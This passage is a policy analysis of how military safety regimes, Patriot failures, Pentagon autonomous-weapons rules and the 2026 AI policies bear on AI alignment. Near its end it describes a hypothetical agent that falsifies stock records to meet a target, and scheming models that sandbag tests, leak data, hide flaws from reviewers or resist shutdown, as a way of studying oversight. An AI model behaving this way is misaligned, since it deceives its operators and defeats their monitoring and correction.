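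American commanders had also turned down a simple form of monitoring. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and they decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and the data revealed the fault. The American forces also needed the Patriot to work, but their commanders chose to go without this data.

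### The friendly aircraft of 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the history behind the Patriot's failures. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air and missile defence for more than 35 years. He explains that in semi-automatic mode the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The designers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept missiles in a nuclear war. Early studies found this mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

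Ballistic missiles changed this, because they arrive too fast for people to control every step. After the Gulf War, the Army was so pleased with the automatic mode that it came to rely on it. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air.

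On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen in the Tornado. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery, but nobody was hurt.

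After the Tornado incident, commanders kept the Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. About a week later, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready. He did not mean for them to fire, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its own seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

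The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board was confident that at least eight of these engagements succeeded. But friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had "trained" its operators "to trust the system's software". This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control.

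Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 missions, or about 1 in 20,000, so a test with 500 flights would have had only about a 2% chance of producing such a loss. But the Army already had other evidence that something was wrong. The electronic system for telling friend from foe had often performed poorly in exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to Ding, operational tests had also shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in training.

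The failure rate looks far worse when measured against the number of times the Patriot fired. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls it "unacceptable" that 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft, a figure that matches Hawley's count of two in 11. Ding counts three in 12, or 25%, because he includes the F-16 incident.

Hawley blames the Army more than the crews, who did what it had trained them to do. People find it very hard to watch a system that is nearly always right and step in at the moment it is wrong. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if the crew formally has control. The board's remedy therefore works only if operators also have enough time and expertise to use their new control.

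The Army added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient, and that tests of new Patriot software still produced similar incidents.

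### Decisions made before a system reaches its users

Ding traces such accidents to how the armed forces buy software. They often use a "waterfall" process, in which officials settle the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators test it near the end. If the operators find a serious problem then, correcting it may be too slow and expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could have changed its settings. He reported the problem, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded the panel anyway.

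Besides the Patriot shootings, Ding studied two other accidents. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Altitude readings from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display didn't indicate whether the altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the system with combat experience, had argued without success for a direct indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours.

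In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen steering controls had confused its crew. When the Navy surveyed its crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold accountable the people who had developed and bought the software.

Ding contrasts these accidents with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the US military flew out more than 120,000 people. An Air Force software team called Kessel Run had developed the planning tool with regular feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this is only one mission. A scheduling error is also less dangerous than a mistaken missile launch, and all four cases are American. Ding chose the other three cases because they were accidents,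 so they do not show how often waterfall projects turn out safely.

His cases weaken the explanation that SUBSAFE and the Patriot differed simply because the Navy cares more about safety than the Army. Vincennes and John S. McCain were both Navy ships. The Navy demanded a signature for every weld on a submarine, but it let a contractor install steering controls on a destroyer without consulting the Navy's own experts on how people use machines.

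### Why the two records differ

No customer, insurer or court forced either program to improve. The table gives the answers to the four questions.

| Question | SUBSAFE | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the measure? | The Navy, with Congress watching | In 1991, the Army's Patriot office, using Israeli data; after 2003, an Army general and the Defense Science Board |
| What did it cost in readiness? | Depth limits, time in shipyards and delayed sea trials | 90 seconds for a restart, or one to two hours for new software; after 2003, freedom to fire |
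| Did the adopter bear the harm? | Yes, including some designers and managers at sea | Army soldiers died in 1991, but British and US Navy airmen died in 2003 |
| Could anyone check? | Auditors and a safety office, before each submarine sailed | Mainly outside reviewers, after each failure |

The danger to its own sailors helps explain the Navy's care, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Scud at Dhahran killed 28 of the Army's own soldiers. The systems also fail differently. A submarine sinking with everyone aboard is an obvious failure, whereas the Patriot's faults appeared only in rare conditions, such as after days of continuous operation or when radars interfered with each other. The rest of the time, it worked well enough for people to trust it. Patriot failures were also easier to blame on an operator. The Army's inquiry into the F/A-18 shootdown recommended a reprimand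 for the officer at battalion headquarters, which Hawley thought was undeserved.

The Navy also had a more stable design to certify than the Army did. Its 1974 manual was still the basis of SUBSAFE in 2003, and a pipe joint does much the same job on every submarine. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War alone, and used the system against a new kind of target. Ding suggests that step-by-step procurement may suit hardware better than software because hardware fails in more predictable ways.

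Most importantly, SUBSAFE gives a veto to people in the Navy who are not responsible for the schedule. Hawley had the relevant knowledge in 1992, but he could only write a paper, and program offices judged their work mainly by schedule and funding. According to Ding, congressional auditors found that the Army had earlier put the Patriot into production even though tests had revealed major problems.

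### Which side AI systems resemble

Current AI systems are much more like the Patriot's software than like submarines. Developers replace models often, failures may appear only in situations testers did not think of, and operators learn to trust a system that is usually right. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), Schmidt and Guertin, who have both headed the Pentagon's office for operational testing, consider how to test military software that changes this quickly. In a 2026 paper with Robert, they argue that forces now deliver new capabilities faster than a procurement system built around hardware can handle. Cedarbaum, Serena and colleagues, in *How Our Growing Software Dependence Threatens National Security* (2026), discuss a related gap between how fast developers produce software and how well anyone can assess it.

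Errors in an AI model can be harder to fix than the Patriot's software error. Once engineers saw the Israeli data, they found the faulty calculation and released a correction in five days. A model that recommends the wrong target may have no single faulty line of code to correct.

SUBSAFE's control of repairs would also be difficult to copy for AI. When a mechanic replaces a valve, the Navy has to recertify only the systems that the work affected, but retraining a model might change any part of its behaviour, so testers would have to repeat every test. If a full set of tests took six weeks and the developer released a new model every three months, testing would take up almost half the time before each version's replacement arrived, and commanders would be under constant pressure to skip it.

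Other parts of SUBSAFE would be easier to adopt. A force could keep signed records of every test and every change to a model, and give an office outside the program the power to refuse deployment. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that AI weapons be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. It argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, which operators can do little about once a weapon is in use. The accidents Ding describes support this argument, though his account of Kessel Run suggests that a single check before the contract would not be enough, because users keep discovering problems afterwards.

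Monitoring is also easier with AI systems than it was with the Patriot in 1991. The crews at Dhahran would have had to attach an external recorder to a system they feared might shut down, whereas AI software can usually log its own inputs and outputs. A force that switched off those logs would have a much weaker excuse than the American commanders had.

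## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

When Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Pentagon had no policy written specifically for weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. It issued one, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012. The Pentagon wrote the directive to govern itself, and no customer, insurer or court had demanded it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it the world's first policy on such weapons. His office at the Pentagon rewrote it in 2023.

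### What the directive requires

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as most homing missiles do. The main requirements apply to both kinds:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
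- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.
- Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off.

After the military fields a weapon, the program must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. When engineers alter the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. These rules cover much of the testing, monitoring and correction that alignment methods involve, but they would not reliably catch a scheming system.

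On the always/never problem, the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not as seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although many people, including some senior officials, believe that American policy does. Horowitz explains that his office left the phrase out on purpose. He describes a future missile that a pilot launches where radio links do not work. The missile finds its own target with image-recognition software, and nobody can call it back. In his view this satisfies the directive, because a commander authorised the use of force and a pilot decided to launch.

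The right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. Horowitz expects that an autonomous tank would need far more supervision than a missile aimed at ships or aircraft, because a tank meets more varied situations and targets. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the rule hard to enforce. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, so an outsider would struggle to show that a weapon fell short of that standard.

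### Who needs senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need two extra approvals. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all agree. Before fielding, all three must agree again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The first review covers the design and the plans for testing, and the second covers the test results, the operators' training and the legal review.

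CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this process "incredibly rigorous", whereas Horowitz calls it a simple checklist based on existing rules. The process applies only to the last group in this table.

| Treatment under the directive | Systems |
|---|---|
| Does not apply | Cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, systems that are not weapons |
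| Testing but no senior review | Semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against incoming objects; weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment |
| Testing and senior review | All other autonomous weapons, including approved ones that have changed substantially |

The directive leaves out several uses of AI that matter here. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already govern cyber systems. Software that only recommends targets to people is arguably not a weapon, so the directive may not cover it either. Yet in Horowitz's interview with ChinaTalk, the main danger described was generals trusting their dashboards too much, rather than killer drones.

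The exemption for defensive weapons is also questionable. Horowitz says ordinary reviews are enough to make such weapons safe, citing the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. But the same exemption appears to cover the Patriot, which went through ordinary reviews and still killed three friendly airmen.

A new version of an approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This rule is hard to apply to models that are retrained often. If a company retrained a drone's targeting model every month and each version counted as new, the drone would need 12 rounds of review a year. But if no version counted as new, the model in use after three years might have little in common with the one officials approved.

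In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The waiver clause does not define urgency, set an end date or require anyone to publish the decision. It covers only the senior review, so a weapon with a waiver would still have to go through testing.

### Why the Pentagon wrote it

According to Edwards (2023), the Pentagon described the directive as a way to prevent unintended attacks by reducing failures in autonomous weapons. An article by the Council on Foreign Relations adds that the Pentagon wanted to avoid accidents that might start or escalate a war. This is almost purely the argument from command, since an army that attacks something by mistake has lost control of its own force.

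The motives for the 2023 revision were more mixed. The Pentagon has to cancel, extend or revise each directive every ten years, and the war in Ukraine had shown the value of weapons that keep working when jamming cuts their radio link. Horowitz also recalls that campaigners thought the Pentagon was secretly stockpiling autonomous weapons, while many people inside it thought such weapons were forbidden. His office therefore wanted to make clear what the armed forces were allowed to build, as well as what they had to check.

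The new text is 24 pages long, up from 15, according to Breaking Defense (2023). It added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review, and a working group to support the reviewers. Experts told the outlet that these additions turned a vague process into a usable procedure without adding major new limits. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, saw the directive as a sign that the Pentagon was serious about having rules, but considered the rules inadequate.

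### What is known about its use

The senior review seems to have considered no weapons for at least its first nine years. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Human Rights Watch reports that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. No later count of approvals, refusals or waivers appears to be public.

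The lack of reviews has several possible explanations. The exemptions cover most of the weapons that existed in 2012, and the directive doesn't regulate research or prototypes, so a project can progress far before it needs approval. The rule may also have discouraged people from proposing autonomous weapons. Horowitz believes myths about the directive did hold the armed forces back. If he is right, the rule reduced readiness mainly because people misread it, which is little evidence of how much delay the Pentagon would knowingly accept.

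There is more evidence about the Pentagon's broader principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February.

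Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But the officials were describing their own work to auditors, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV carried their report. A chapter on the future describes a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

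This does not break the directive, which never required a person to start every attack, but it anticipates giving people the kind of supervising job that Patriot crews did badly. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement describes current practice, not the future the chapter discusses.

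On 5 June the President ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by 3 September. The order was part of a memorandum that told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, as reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). The Pentagon had not published an updated directive by 4 December, three months after the deadline, though it may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The scope of the rule is also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

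Congress might turn parts of the directive into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would make the senior review a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require ways for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that returns the weapon to manual control, and records of how it selected its targets. A new database would collect failures and near misses. The bill would forbid using AI or autonomous systems to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Otherwise it supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to make the most of them. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work as intended, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

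By mid-November, the House had passed its own version of the bill, the Senate had not taken up the committee's bill after a failed vote in July, and staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Jack Reed, the committee's likely next chairman, is one of two senators whose proposal supplied most of the text on autonomous weapons, so the rules could return even if this bill expires.

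Meanwhile the Pentagon is building an organisation to field these weapons faster. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a first working version of the command. If Congress does not grant the command the powers it wants, Hegseth can delegate some of his own, according to the memorandum.

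In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the planners wrote that they would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand. These tests should expose drones that miss their targets or lose their signal, but they are less likely to expose rare errors, such as the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft.

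The Senate committee's version of the command would also have authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An organisation created to spread autonomous weapons would then help judge whether they were ready. The Navy's submarine program, by contrast, gave a veto to people who were not responsible for the schedule.

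### What officers trust

If officers want control over AI weapons for their own reasons, they should trust such weapons more when people supervise them. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College tested this in October 2023 on officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who include many future generals and admirals. Most were aged 36 to 55.

In the experiment Lushenko (2026) describes in *AI, trust, and the war room*, each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army uses a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied at random, including the technology's purpose and precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian casualties, and whether national or international rules applied. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could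 estimate each feature's effect separately.

Average trust rose with precision, from 0.59 at the lowest level to 0.62 at the middle level and 0.70 at the highest. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) and for protection (0.66) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control than when it was fully autonomous, and more when international rules applied.

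This supports the idea that officers want reliability and control, and the result on international rules suggests that some even welcome outside oversight. Lushenko also offers a less flattering explanation, that international rules may spread the blame for civilian deaths. Trust was above the midpoint of the scale even at the lowest precision, so these officers were not hostile to AI. Lushenko applies the results to strategic decisions, although the scenarios describe battlefield uses.

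Officers in the survey did not have to accept any drawback, such as a month's delay or a slower weapon, in exchange for more control. Their trust in a system also may not determine whether they approve it. Lushenko argued in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that officers can approve systems they do not trust.

### Restraint or reassurance

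The directive could be voluntary restraint or mainly a response to critics and allies. The timing of the original version favours restraint. The international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, after the directive came out. Human Rights Watch published its first major report against such weapons only two days before the Pentagon signed the directive, too late to have prompted it. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) was written by the official who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, so the work also began inside the Pentagon.

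By 2023 reassurance mattered more. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the revision, presented it as a way for the United States to remain a leader in safety, and Horowitz values the "strong signal" that it sends abroad. He also thinks it helps the armed forces, because soldiers may be more willing to use a weapon that has passed an extra review. These motives are compatible with restraint, but the directive can send a signal without restraining anyone. Restraint would require someone to refuse or delay a weapon because of the directive, and there is no public example of that.

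Horowitz's defence of the directive has a similar weakness. He argues that it does not unduly burden the armed forces because it mostly collects requirements that every weapon must already meet. If so, the Pentagon gave up little by adopting it. The directive is good evidence that the Pentagon wants weapons that do what commanders intend, but weak evidence that it would give up much to get them. The overdue revision will be a better test, because the senior review could now delay weapons that the Pentagon wants to field quickly.

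The people who asked for the rule were mostly civilian policy officials rather than the commanders who would use the weapons. In 2026 the President pushed to change it, while senators pushed to make it permanent. At least until 2022, the rule reduced readiness only slightly, apart from making people who misunderstood it cautious.

The Pentagon would bear only part of the harm from a failure. An autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target might kill American or allied troops, but it might just as easily kill foreign civilians, and a drone has no crew to lose. The Pentagon therefore has less incentive to be careful with these weapons than with submarines.

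People inside the government can check whether the Pentagon follows the directive, but outsiders would find this difficult. The test office can examine weapons, and GAO can question the people who build them. A law of December 2024 also requires the Pentagon to report regularly to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so some legislators may know how many there are. The public can read the directive but can't see how the reviewers have applied it.

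## The Pentagon's 2026 AI policy and its dispute with Anthropic

The directive on autonomous weapons covers only some military uses of AI. In 2026 the American government issued two general AI policies. The Pentagon's January strategy put speed first and named testing as a possible obstacle. A June presidential memorandum also demanded speed, but it required every AI system to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which comes close to requiring alignment. Between the two policies, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over who may limit what a military model does.

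### The January strategy

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued the strategy on 9 January. In it, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment. The word may refer to AI models or to agreement between offices, since elsewhere the strategy uses "aligned" for plans that match each other. Even if it refers to models, accepting imperfect alignment commits the Pentagon to little, because nobody has a perfectly aligned model and any army that uses AI accepts some risk. The practical measures are better evidence of how much risk the Pentagon would take.

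The Pentagon's 2026 AI policy requires its digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for their latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. If engineers need 15 days to install a model on a classified network, testers have about two weeks to find out how it behaves in military work. The Pentagon therefore has to rely heavily on the tests the company ran before release, and a company that sells mainly to businesses may not have checked how its model plans an air campaign.

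The strategy also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate blockers, alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring, and tells them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The board cannot abolish the operational test office's role, because Congress has written it into law. The detailed rules are easier to waive, including the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems that took effect in December 2024. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers.

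In terms of the adoption rule, the strategy also raises a program office's loss from delay without raising its loss from a failure. The strategy's leading projects must report every month how fast they deploy, and decisions about future funding depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. An office that tests for an extra month will report slower deployment and fewer users, and it gets no credit under the strategy for preventing a failure.

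Speed can also make a system safer, because a force that updates its software quickly can fix faults sooner. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the Scud hit. The strategy calls for feedback from operators "within days not years", which resembles how Kessel Run repaired its planning tool during the evacuation of Kabul. But this is a better reason to correct known faults quickly than to adopt new models quickly, since nobody has found the new models' faults yet.

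### The June memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, and it keeps the January strategy's emphasis on speed. It differs mainly in its section on "assurance", which sets a standard for every AI system these agencies adopt and requires the agencies to test whether systems meet it.

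| Subject | January strategy | June memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Deployable within 30 days of public release | Available "without delay"; faster buying procedures due by 3 October |
| Testing | Among the areas where officials must remove blockers | Required for all systems; standard methods due by 3 October |
| Standard for models | "Objectively truthful" answers, no limits on lawful military use | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable |
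| Suppliers | "Any lawful use" in all AI contracts by 8 July | No power to disable or materially alter a system without government approval |

The memorandum requires the Pentagon to revise its policies to match it, and a board inside the department presumably cannot waive a president's order. But the order does not specify how much testing is enough, so the board could shorten a test plan from three months to three days and officials could still argue that the Pentagon had tested the system.

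Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Horowitz sees more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum it replaced. In Nguyen and Horowitz, he adds that the larger problem is whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the policy. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text affirms constitutional rights without substantively protecting them.

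Nguyen points to a change in who tests AI models. Under Biden, companies voluntarily submitted their most advanced models to a civilian standards body. Trump's memorandum moves testing into the national-security agencies and makes it a condition of their contracts. A state program that wanted aligned systems for its own sake would probably do the same, since it knows its missions better than a civilian body does. But the agency under pressure to adopt a model also decides whether it has passed.

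### Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable

The memorandum defines each of its four words, and the definitions overlap with what alignment researchers study. Pistillo and Stix (2025) describe a model as misaligned when its goals, and therefore its behaviour, deviate from what people intended. They wrote their paper, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for scheming.

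| Word | Definition in the memorandum | Nearest idea in alignment research | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Good behaviour in tests | Good behaviour only when somebody is checking |
| Robustness | Maintains its performance in varied circumstances, even unintended ones | Good behaviour in new situations | Skilful pursuit of a wrong aim everywhere |
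| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Training a model to have the intended aims | Badly chosen objectives, or training that only seems to have worked |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it | Oversight, and a model's acceptance of correction | A system that hides what it is doing |

In a hypothetical example of the gaps, an air base tells the AI agent managing its spare parts to keep at least 90% of them in stock, according to the base's records. The agent learns to meet the target by entering parts that don't exist. It meets the written requirement every day, so a careless tester would call it reliable, and it is robust if it still meets the target when deliveries stop. Engineers could steer it towards a better objective, but only after they notice the problem. Officers can monitor the stock figures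 and switch the agent off, but the agent is falsifying those figures.

Under a stricter reading, this would count as a fault, since an officer could say that "as required" always included keeping honest records. Much therefore depends on how agencies turn the definitions into tests. Steerability is the closest of the four to alignment, because it concerns a system's internal behaviour as well as its results. But it describes what people can do to a system, while alignment describes the aims the system actually has, so a highly steerable model can still have the wrong aims if nobody has steered it well. The definition also doesn't specify whose objectives count, though the rest of the memorandum leaves little doubt that the chain of command should set them.

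The memorandum also orders agencies to give priority to research on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No insurer or court demanded this, and the stated purpose is to fulfil mission requirements, "including constitutional protections". As written, the order is the clearest case so far of a state seeking alignment research for its own reasons.

### From the order to practice

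The wording of the order makes buying AI more urgent than making it controllable. Named officials had until 3 October to change procurement so that agencies could quickly adopt the most advanced models. The research instruction has no deadline, no official in charge and no budget.

Officials had to draw up a plan for new computing facilities, including the test range, by 3 September. The memorandum sets no date for opening the range and makes it depend on Congress providing the money. In late November, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee said that Congress still had to settle the overall totals for the 2027 budget, according to a news item carried with Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. Agencies could spend existing funds on the research, but new money was uncertain almost two months into the budget year.

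Staff may be just as scarce. The memorandum tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and asks officials to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts. GAO had already found most posts vacant in the Pentagon office that teaches responsible AI.

Outsiders can check few of the deadlines. They can check the overdue update of the autonomous weapons directive, but an annex also due by 3 September is classified. The standard test methods, which the intelligence agencies help to write, go to White House officials for review before any publication. A document may be finished on time without the public seeing it, and officials who did miss a deadline would face little embarrassment. Nor could anyone sue, because the memorandum states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

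The standard may become easier to check once it is written into contracts. In its client advisory *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's terms into requirements for their suppliers. A clause that made payment depend on a specific test would bind both sides far more than the word "steerable" does.

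### AI-written code as "unverified input"

The Pentagon has put one precaution into force in much more detail. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, signed an instruction on software on 31 August, which took effect on 8 September. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) encourages programmers to use AI, which it calls "a significant force multiplier", but sets conditions:

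- Teams must treat code that AI writes as "unverified input" and review it at least about as rigorously as code that people write.
- A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- Authorised officials must be able to audit and monitor the AI tools.
- Teams must record which models, versions and important datasets they used.

Another rule requires the responsible part of the Pentagon to set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability in the finished software, check before deployment that the system meets them, and keep monitoring them while it is in use. The January strategy had treated testing as a possible obstacle. The September instruction is mostly meant to speed up testing, for example by having testers accept validated results from automated tests, but it keeps periodic independent cyber tests by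 the government.

The rule on human review requires a person to check a model's work before it reaches a weapon, because the work might be wrong. This check does not depend on knowing whether the model is aligned. Alignment researchers call this general approach AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if the model is working against its operators. Human review works less well against a scheming model than against a careless one, because a reviewer who can spot an ordinary bug may miss a flaw that a person or model has hidden on purpose.

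The rule will also take more time to follow as programmers use more AI. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a day, 5 of them to safety-critical functions, and each of those takes half an hour to review, for a total of 2.5 hours a day. If AI lets the team make ten times as many changes, the reviews will take 25 hours a day, which is more than three full-time reviewers can manage. The team can then hire reviewers, slow down or read less carefully, and a monthly report on deployment speed makes the last option tempting.

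The instruction does not apply to software funded as research or as a prototype until it moves into procurement or operational use, and any part of the Pentagon can request an exception. Still, Pentagon officials imposed human review on their own programmers as a safeguard, even though it takes working time every day.

### The argument that old principles already cover scheming

Pistillo and Stix argue that two of the Pentagon's existing principles already imply testing for scheming, so it does not need a new one. Its 2020 ethical principles for AI require systems to be reliable and governable. According to a 2025 Pentagon testing guidebook, users can count on a reliable system to do its job well and to avoid harmful or unwanted actions. A governable system is one that its users can disengage or switch off if it shows unintended behaviour.

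According to Pistillo and Stix, a scheming model is neither reliable nor governable. It is unreliable because it might misstate facts, deliberately perform badly in a test, or secretly send classified data to the press. It is ungovernable because operators cannot respond to behaviour they don't see, and because the model might resist being switched off. Following the principles of reliability and governability therefore requires looking for scheming.

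They concede that, to their knowledge, no test can guarantee that a model will behave as people intend. Tests can only turn up evidence that it won't, much as a background check does with a job applicant. They want agencies to decide in advance what results they would accept, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the scores. They also suggest that the Pentagon, which signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025 to develop prototypes, could make the larger production contracts depend on the results.

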